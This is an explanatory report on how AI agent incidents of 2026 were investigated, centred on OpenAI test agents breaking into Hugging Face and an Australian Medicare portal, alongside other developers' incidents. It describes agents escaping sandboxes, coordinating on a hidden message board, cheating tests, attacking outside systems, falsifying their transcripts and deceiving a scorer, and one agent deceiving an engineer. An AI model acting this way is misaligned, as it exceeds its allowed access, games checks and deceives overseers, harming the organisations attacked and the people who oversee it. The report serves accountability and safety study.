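President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in 2021 to examine major cyberattacks and security failures. Its designers modelled it loosely on the NTSB, but it was an advisory body that met for selected cases and could not compel evidence. Senior officials served alongside experts from technology companies, who kept their ordinary jobs.

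Jeff Greene led the White House team that drafted the order and later served on the board. His *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) is sympathetic but lists several design mistakes. The board completed three reviews. The first covered a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and the second covered a hacking group called Lapsus$. Greene thinks Lapsus$ was a poor choice because the group was already well known and the board had no special access to evidence about it.

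The board's third and most important review examined a 2023 breach of Microsoft's Exchange Online email service, in which Chinese hackers stole tens of thousands of emails from senior US officials' accounts. Microsoft cooperated with the review. The board's 2024 report criticised the company's security culture and found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority.

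Greene takes this as proof that the board could influence one of the world's most valuable companies. The case does show that a board without subpoena power can publish a harsh report about a company that cooperates. But Nadella's message was an instruction, so it doesn't show how much safer Microsoft's products became. Microsoft also sells a lot of software to the government, which gave it more reason to cooperate than many companies would have. Greene himself wants the board to have a limited power to compel cooperation, though he expects it would rarely need to use it.

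Conflicts of interest were hard to avoid. The encyclopedia article *Cyber Safety Review Board* lists a Microsoft lawyer and a senior vice president of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, among the members. Members with ties to a company under review could recuse themselves, and according to Greene they often had to. But the board lost expertise with each recusal and could not easily add voting members to replace those who stepped aside. Recusing a company's own staff also leaves its competitors on the board, and they may gain from a critical report. The NTSB handles this better because it takes expertise from the parties but lets only its own members vote.

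Greene thinks the biggest mistake may have been the board's closeness to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies respond to attacks. The board's recommendations went through CISA's director to the Secretary of Homeland Security. In late 2024, while the government was responding to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telephone networks, companies feared that anything they told CISA would reach the board. Greene spent months assuring them otherwise. He was surprised that companies were more willing to share embarrassing details with criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than with CISA. Victims can evidently become less willing to ask for emergency help when the organization providing it also investigates.

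The Cyber Safety Review Board was reviewing Salt Typhoon when the Trump administration dismissed all its members in January 2025, and it never finished the review. The Department of Homeland Security's memo ended memberships across the department's advisory committees, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The administration could dismiss the members by memo because an executive order had created the board, whereas abolishing the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) would need the consent of Congress, which has so far protected its funding.

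The next month, Troy Edgar, the nominee for deputy secretary of the department, told senators that the board would return "at the right time", MeriTalk reported. In May, four senators urged the department to re-establish it, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025). By September 2025, the administration had left Biden's order in force but had not appointed new members.

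There is no public sign that the board has been revived since. By November 2026, members of Congress had introduced at least two bills to create a new board for cyber and AI incidents (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*; DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

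## Who investigated the Hugging Face incident, and on what terms?

The Cyber Safety Review Board apparently still had no members in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI investigated the incident itself, with advisers it had hired, and invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. The researchers spent six days in its offices. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine, and it could redact their report.

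### Warning signs

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. They worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally keep its models from carrying out cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure their full ability.

Similar behaviour had appeared in training two months earlier. The account in OpenAI's technical report begins on May 8, when an agent needed online files it could not open and tried to break out to the internet. By mid-May, agents were leaving one another notes in a shared internal service. By May 26, some had reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team observed both the notes and the forbidden access.

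On June 27 a security monitor raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity knocked the service out, and responders then discovered that someone, evidently the agents, had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it had found, and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

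The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's staff had failed to notice the misbehaviour for weeks. OpenAI's report, which came out later that month, describes a failure more like the Marshall center's handling of the O-rings. Some staff had noticed the misbehaviour in May and again in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

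### The attack and the admission

The best count of the agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote the report with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a new message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

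About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Most or all of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly sold model. Many agents were given tasks that turned out to be impossible and began looking for ways to cheat. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online, and shared them on the board.

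The attack grew rapidly the next day. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand quickly took part. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. The researchers found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so. By July 13, when Hugging Face cut off their access, the agents had run their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

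Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not yet know whose model the system used. Hugging Face had found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public and had reported the attack to law enforcement.

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's internal systems. While cleaning up, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on July 20 the two companies shared their findings. OpenAI (2026) admitted on July 21 that its models were responsible. The company had learned of the attack about a week after the attack ended, and might have taken longer if the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's systems.

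The admission did not satisfy Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She wanted far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it", according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026).

### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's investigation. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to check its understanding of what the agents had done. CrowdStrike was among the experts retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers. Companies often have investigators assist their lawyers because this can help keep the investigators' work out of later lawsuits.

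The 37-page report is fairly candid about how the agents came to behave as they did. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board.

OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded this conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website didn't let it set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and earned its reward. During one of the training runs behind the research model, such probing became more frequent, and unauthorised communication between agents became more serious.

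These are the root-cause findings that other developers most need, and the only evidence for them is OpenAI's own account. That account is also the only evidence that the safeguards in OpenAI's commercial products would have caught the attack. The claim is plausible, since METR also thought that the missing cyber safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But OpenAI sells those products, and it described its own experiments on some of them as preliminary.

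The report is much weaker on what people did. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The report recorded the on-call staff's June 27 advice but not their reasons for it. The Rogers Commission spent much of its time on the equivalent question of why people who had seen a warning went ahead.

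Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that OpenAI had left out the prompt it gave the agents and the messages they wrote to one another, some of which its staff had already shown at Black Hat, a security conference, on August 5. Hugging Face's post-mortem, published on July 29, was a few pages shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

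### What the outside researchers could ask

On July 29 OpenAI reached an agreement with METR. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They could try to answer seven questions, here in shortened form:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
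4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question. It is a good question because the creators of the test, ExploitGym, estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be attacked in the intended way. But outside researchers built ExploitGym, so the agreement allowed criticism of their test while excluding how well OpenAI's own safeguards worked.

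The agreement also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how far the security breach had gone. It excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs as well. METR had published a proposal for fuller investigations the day before. The Decoder reports that METR estimated such an investigation could take weeks or months.

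OpenAI set the investigation's scope as June 26 to July 13. It explained that agents first gained administrator access to the internal service on June 26 and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. Nearly all the evidence dated from July 7 or later, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13.

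The dates make sense for a study of the attack on Hugging Face alone. They leave out the message boards of May, when an early intervention might have prevented everything that followed, and July 19, when agents took control of a cluster of computers inside OpenAI. A Challenger investigation with similar limits would have started at ignition and left out the decision to launch.

### Three visits

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The researchers soon found they had too little evidence, and OpenAI invited them back twice.

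| Visit | Evidence available | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts, later about 280; the full contents of the message board, late on the last day | Too little to draw confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 transcripts and the full message board | A better picture, but from a minority of the relevant activity |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts and the full message board | A nearly complete record of the agents that used the board |

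Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text). OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. On August 3 the researchers asked for a broader set, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI accepted, saying that assembling the data would take much longer.

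The researchers then took a random sample of messages and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity, and offered a fuller set on August 12.

From the fuller set, the researchers learned that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also learned that a name that kept appearing in the messages, which they had taken for a phase of some project, usually belonged to an agent that had handed out much of the work. A report based on the first two visits would have missed one of the main organisers.

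OpenAI deserves credit for providing data it had no obligation to share, and for confirming a flaw in its own selection. But the researchers got the data because OpenAI agreed, and they had been prepared to publish without it. An investigator who could subpoena the data would not have had to choose between publishing quickly and publishing a complete report.

### What they could not check

The outside researchers could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant the outside team could not change the conditions and see whether the model attacked again, as engineers normally would to test a theory about a cause.

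The three researchers also had to rely on AI for most of the reading, because they could not get through more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. They used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The copies made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description. METR's AI analyst reported the episode without making clear that the agent had been deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents had approved the change. METR found no specific evidence that its AI analysts had lied, but could not rule it out. Using another company's model would have reduced this risk, but would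 have meant showing OpenAI's transcripts to a competitor.

Even the analysis depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI's cyber safeguards hindered the researchers until the company let them use the model without these filters. Hugging Face had the same problem when it tried to study the attack with commercial models, which would not process the attackers' commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

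The researchers also ran short of time. They made twelve automated searches of the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, but could not use much of what three of the searches found on the final visit. One of those three looked for agents evading security checks.

The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, mostly to understand the data and how staff had interpreted the agents' behaviour. Nobody had asked them to find out who knew what in May and June, and they did not try to do so in their report.

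### Two reports that disagree

The OpenAI and METR reports both came out on August 26, and they give different reasons for the attack. OpenAI described it as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents had worked out, within hours of finding one another, how to produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate.

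METR's explanation is more convincing because it includes a detailed reconstruction and the agents' own words. The difference also matters for prevention, because a developer can respond to the theft of answers by guarding them better, but this does little to stop models from working together to deceive their examiner.

The reports also seem to conflict over whether the evidence was intact. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it had observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 (about 7%) of the transcripts OpenAI had supplied, though all appeared to be small tests. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant different logs. METR could not resolve the conflict because it had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and its terms did not include confirming OpenAI's claims. A single investigating body with access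 to both sets of staff would have had to settle on one account or explain why it could not.

### A good precedent?

The researchers took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000 at list prices. They used this access for the investigation, so it does not look like a serious conflict of interest.

OpenAI's control over the text is more troubling. It had agreed that the researchers could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that was not already public. The private version of the report quoted the agents' reasoning more than a hundred times. OpenAI allowed thirty quotations in the public version, citing its intellectual property. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The researchers made changes in response to OpenAI's comments on structure, emphasis and tone.

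METR's report opens by stating that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. In a footnote, METR discloses that it relies on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. It says these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although the researchers stood by their substantive claims.

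This admission is unusually honest, and it is also the best argument against the arrangement, because readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been sharper. The NTSB also depends on companies' cooperation, but it decides what to publish, and no company can end its access by not inviting it back.

METR nevertheless called the exercise an "excellent precedent". Outside investigators began work while OpenAI was still investigating, read raw transcripts that developers normally keep private, published within a month, and corrected the public understanding of why the agents had attacked. In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one. Someone who believes that has good reason to want companies to let outside investigators in quickly, even on imperfect terms.

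Critics objected that the team was too small and its scope too narrow, and that no other industry would call a report independent if its subject could redact it. They also worried that OpenAI would get credit for an independent investigation without having faced one. The critics are right about the label, because the terms the researchers worked under were not independent, even though their reasoning was, as far as anyone can tell.

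These terms will be a good precedent if companies treat them as a minimum, so that outsiders learn more from each incident. The questions OpenAI excluded this time may stay excluded if companies instead treat the terms as the standard way to settle public doubts.

### Neglected engineering

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks the story of rogue machines is a distraction. In an interview posted by the institute, she blamed OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices and accountability". She argued that talk of autonomous models lets the company escape responsibility while advertising its products as powerful.

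The timeline considerably supports her view. OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet in May, let a suspicious run continue in June, and restarted its tests two days after discovering that the internal service had been compromised. The lessons in OpenAI's report include giving each system as little access as possible and keeping systems separate, both of which security engineers have recommended for decades.

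Khlaaf goes too far in saying that basic practices "could have perfectly prevented" the incident. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and good engineering reduces the damage from such flaws but can't rule them out. Her explanation also doesn't explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack that they recognised as out of bounds. Even a developer with excellent sandboxes would want to know why, because it eventually releases its models into less secure environments.

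The outside investigation could not test her argument because its scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards. It therefore produced 91 pages on the models' behaviour and almost nothing on the engineering, so a reader could easily conclude that the models were the whole problem.

### Beside the Rogers Commission

The Rogers Commission also had flaws, but it did better than the METR and Redwood investigation on most of the six features that determine what an inquiry can achieve.

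| Feature | Rogers Commission | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Partial: the President chose the members, but NASA supplied money and labour | Partial: unpaid by OpenAI, but dependent on it for access and subject to its redactions |
| Power to compel evidence | Partial: federal agencies had to supply information, but it had no subpoena | None |
| Technical expertise | Strong: 13 members, a staff of dozens and thousands of supporting workers | Strong on AI behaviour, but only three people |
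| Scope | Broad: technical causes, management and safety problems unrelated to the accident | Narrow: seven questions, and in practice one week |
| Publication | Strong: report, appendices and hearing transcripts | Partial: a detailed report with redactions |
| Follow-up | Partial: an outside audit of two recommendations | None: OpenAI's planned repairs were out of scope |

The outside researchers published 36 days after OpenAI's admission, while the Rogers Commission took about four months. They also explained their methods and doubts in more detail than most official inquiries do, including the errors made by their AI analysts.

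The investigators had better evidence in one respect than the Challenger commission, which had to piece together the teleconference before the launch from notes and memories. The agents left a written record of almost everything they did and much of their reasoning, though some of it was false. But that record covers only the agents, and an investigator would have needed emails, internal messages and sworn interviews to examine the decisions of OpenAI's staff, as the commission did for NASA's and Thiokol's managers.

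The Rogers Commission and the METR researchers both relied at first on material selected by the organisation under investigation. The commission stopped doing so within two weeks. The METR researchers could ask for more data but could not take charge of OpenAI's investigation or assess it. There seems to be no public account of whether OpenAI excluded the staff who had handled the June alert from its own review, as Rogers had asked NASA to do with the people who had decided to launch.

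### Three dismissals

An outside investigation of an AI company will sometimes need an employee to volunteer information, as Thiokol's Allan McDonald did before the Rogers Commission. In October, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how safely an employee could do that.

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni replied a week later in an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, which had overseen the Hugging Face review, and two other advisory bodies. They worried that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals were making their former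 colleagues afraid to speak.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

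OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but it gave no specifics. It called the violations a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

An outsider cannot tell which of these accounts is right. AI developers have secrets to protect, and an employee can break a sensible rule with good motives. OpenAI might also have had legal reasons to say little about former staff. But it has asked the public to trust its judgement without describing what the researchers shared or which rule they broke. It is also not publicly known whether Korbak's contacts with METR concerned the Hugging Face investigation. The dismissals became known five weeks after METR's report, so they are unlikely to have affected what staff told the investigators in July and August.

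An employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over the way he talked to METR may say as little as possible in the next investigation, whether or not the dismissal was fair. By Roger Boisjoly's account, Thiokol's engineers came under similar pressure, but they could point out that a presidential commission had asked for their testimony. OpenAI's staff spoke to METR at the invitation of their employer, which also decides what counts as saying too much. A subpoena would give employees a legal duty to answer and make it harder for a company to treat their answers as misconduct, though it would not remove the fear of losing a job.

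## What have governments done about AI agent incidents?

By the first week of December 2026, no government was known to have published its own account of what caused the Hugging Face attack. Legislators and regulators had sent OpenAI questions and subpoenas, and the White House had told the whole industry to report incidents immediately. Australia had completed a review of a separate incident but had not released the findings.

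By then governments had several other incidents to consider. An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian health portal. Anthropic's models had attacked three organisations, filed visa applications with the US State Department and sent a false tip to the police. Google's Gemini had hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Fischer and Presta note that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

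### The Senate inquiry

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. On September 10 he opened his investigation with a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He asked 16 questions and requested documents about the incident and about OpenAI's policies in general, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026). He also asked about "other incidents of AI models going rogue", so his investigation was much broader than the seven questions METR had agreed with OpenAI.

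Hawley said OpenAI was reckless not to take more drastic action once its researchers knew that agents were misbehaving. Stanciuc noted that the evidence for this charge came from OpenAI's own report, which dates the first sightings to May. Hawley was therefore asking why people who had seen the warning signs let the tests continue, which METR had no mandate to examine.

He also asked what OpenAI had done since. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions) on its most advanced models until it finished its security work. It had also promised to monitor the models' written reasoning more widely. METR's terms excluded these measures, so the subcommittee could be the first outside body to check them.

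On the same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess the risks of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's spokesperson told both senators that the company had conducted "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The reply was a weak answer to Hawley, who had read the report and was asking about what it left out.

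It is unclear what OpenAI sent Hawley by his October 1 deadline, or whether the subcommittee has since issued a subpoena, held a hearing or drafted a report.

Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley also supported his inquiry with recent warnings about the existential risk of AI. His letter mentioned three Anthropic researchers who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A senator is entitled to investigate with a law in mind, but OpenAI's staff will probably be more guarded with him than with an investigator who only wanted to know what happened.

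### Police and prosecutors

It is unclear whether the FBI or any other agency opened a criminal case after Hugging Face reported the attack in July.

A prosecutor would struggle to apply existing law to the attack. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta point out that when an agent acts by itself, there may be no identifiable person who intended the act. The security expert Marc Rogers told Politico that the same acts by a human would bring "clear and vigorous prosecution", according to The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?*.

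The threat of a criminal case matters for investigating causes as well as for punishment. It probably helped the Deepwater Horizon commission get its evidence. An AI developer with little to fear from prosecutors has less reason to share evidence with other investigators.

The Federal Trade Commission and California's attorney general have both subpoenaed OpenAI, but neither is known to have published findings about the incidents.

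### The White House and the visa applications

President Donald Trump formed the Super Intelligence Force at the end of September, after a series of breaches by AI agents raised public concern. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. Trump also signed an accord with the leaders of the main AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The accord endorsed outside auditors and precautions against several dangers, including unintended actions by AI models. It has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

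The Force has no statutory authority either, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is its chairman. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering.

Anthropic asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the episode to the government and made it public in October.

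Within days, the Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action." *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as the Force's first action and a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. But the Force did not specify what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident, and without a statute it could not impose a penalty of its own.

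The Force does not appear to have investigated the case further. An accident investigator would want to know why a test model could reach a live government site, why nobody noticed for four months, and why the model treated a broken practice form as a reason to use the real one. The case did no serious harm, so the people involved have little to lose by explaining it, which makes it a good near miss to study.

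The Force adopted its charter on October 15, at its first official meeting, which started a 120-day clock that runs out on February 12, 2027. The Rogers Commission also had 120 days, but it had to explain one accident. The Force has to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, it commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three kinds of risk:

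- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

The last of these could include agent incidents, but a report on a category of risk is unlikely to establish who knew what at OpenAI in June.

Attendees at the meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael was assigned to design a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

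Michael's reporting system should help officials learn about incidents sooner, but nobody has announced who would investigate the reports or whether the public would see them.

### From threats to leniency

A month later, the Force changed its approach. At a private White House meeting on November 12, it urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for at least the next 12 months so that companies would be more willing to report them. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) attributes this account to an unnamed official, who said the old standards for regulatory action might discourage companies from sharing information.

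There is a good case for leniency toward companies that report incidents candidly. Hoefer notes that a candid report reveals what engineers knew and when, which helps people prevent the next incident but also helps plaintiffs and prosecutors. Hawley's use of OpenAI's report is a mild example of a report being used against the company that wrote it.

Aviation regulators offer such leniency too, but the NTSB investigates accidents whether or not anyone volunteers an explanation. The Force offered leniency before the government had an investigator for AI incidents, so a company could report an incident and avoid a penalty without ever having to explain the cause. The government would then have given up some deterrence and might learn little in return.

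The offer may also be worth less to companies than it sounds, because a federal task force cannot bind state attorneys general or people who sue for damages. It is unclear whether the advice will affect the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, so a cautious company lawyer would probably still want to keep an incident report short.

### The Medicare portal

The fullest official record of an agent incident outside the United States comes from Australia. On November 23 Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from these documents.

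OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company waited another four weeks to tell the Australian government. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. Canberra time on September 10, using an address where the public can report security flaws.

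The email described a "security vulnerability" that had let a model run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed its files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered to brief the agency.

Services Australia did not notice the email until its cybersecurity team found it during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Staff began testing the claim on Monday, September 14, and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

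OpenAI deserves most, but not all, of the blame for the delay. The agency's staff treated the message as an ordinary report of a software flaw, which is how OpenAI had presented it. They were sensible to check the flaw before alarming anyone. But whatever the check found, someone should have immediately passed on the news that a foreign company's agent had entered a government system. The documents also show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

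According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. It also promised to create its own Australian task force to help prevent future attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

On August 26, when OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack, it had known for at least two weeks that another of its agents had broken into an Australian government portal. It did not tell Australia for another two weeks. The terms it had agreed with METR for the Hugging Face investigation excluded the question of whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern. An investigator free to ask that question would have had good reason to request a list of other breaches.

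### Finding out late

In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip during another of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October. The company detected the tip in late September and notified the police in early October. The police criticised the company for taking about two months to detect and report it.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer told those affected |
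|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |
| Hugging Face | July 10–13 | July 20 | July 20 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |

In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. The Force's demand for immediate disclosure might have shortened OpenAI's delay in reporting, but not the time before either company knew, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed.

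California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but all three define these incidents narrowly. California gives developers 15 days to report one, or 24 hours after discovery if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027 with a 72-hour limit. Fischer and Presta found no breakout so far that clearly met any of the three definitions.

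OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old records. Regulators could require companies to do this regularly, which might reveal more than a shorter deadline would.

### Australia's rapid review

Australia's government set up a taskforce and, in September, ordered a rapid review of how well the country's laws and AI governance could deal with hacks by AI systems, according to The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026).

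The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review with five other bodies, including the national cyber coordinator, the country's electronic intelligence agency and the AI Safety Institute. The review therefore had plenty of technical expertise but little independence. Services Australia also took part, although it owned the portal and had taken more than a day to notice OpenAI's email.

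The official title refers to "Australian Government arrangements", so the review seems to have covered mainly how the government had prepared and responded. That was reasonable for a quick internal review, but it largely left OpenAI to answer the more important question of why its agent attacked a government site when its task was to research medical spending.

On November 10 the Australian government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It did not release the findings or the report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Some details of how the agent broke in may need to stay secret, but that reason hardly applies to a timeline of who told whom, and the government released one two weeks later when Senator Payman asked. The public has learned more about the delays from her request than from the review.

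One recommendation is that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. This could include incidents that the American state laws miss. The government is considering options for a "failure to prevent" offence. For such offences, prosecutors usually have to show that a company failed to stop a wrongful act, without having to prove that anyone in charge intended it. That would avoid the problem of intent in the American hacking law.

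The Australian government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government intends to create a regulator and introduce "significant penalties". The government had a legislative plan only about two months after learning of the breach, but voters and members of parliament will have to judge the law without having seen the findings behind it.

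### Incidents in British government tests

Sometimes a government is running the agent that misbehaves. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, disclosed two such cases soon after OpenAI and Anthropic revealed incidents in their own tests. One agent ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute said the agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

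The Mythos 5 agent caused, or at least attempted, the more serious damage. According to The Week, it created fake online identities, tried to deceive a software engineer and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. Other programs often depend on such projects, so one malicious change can spread widely.

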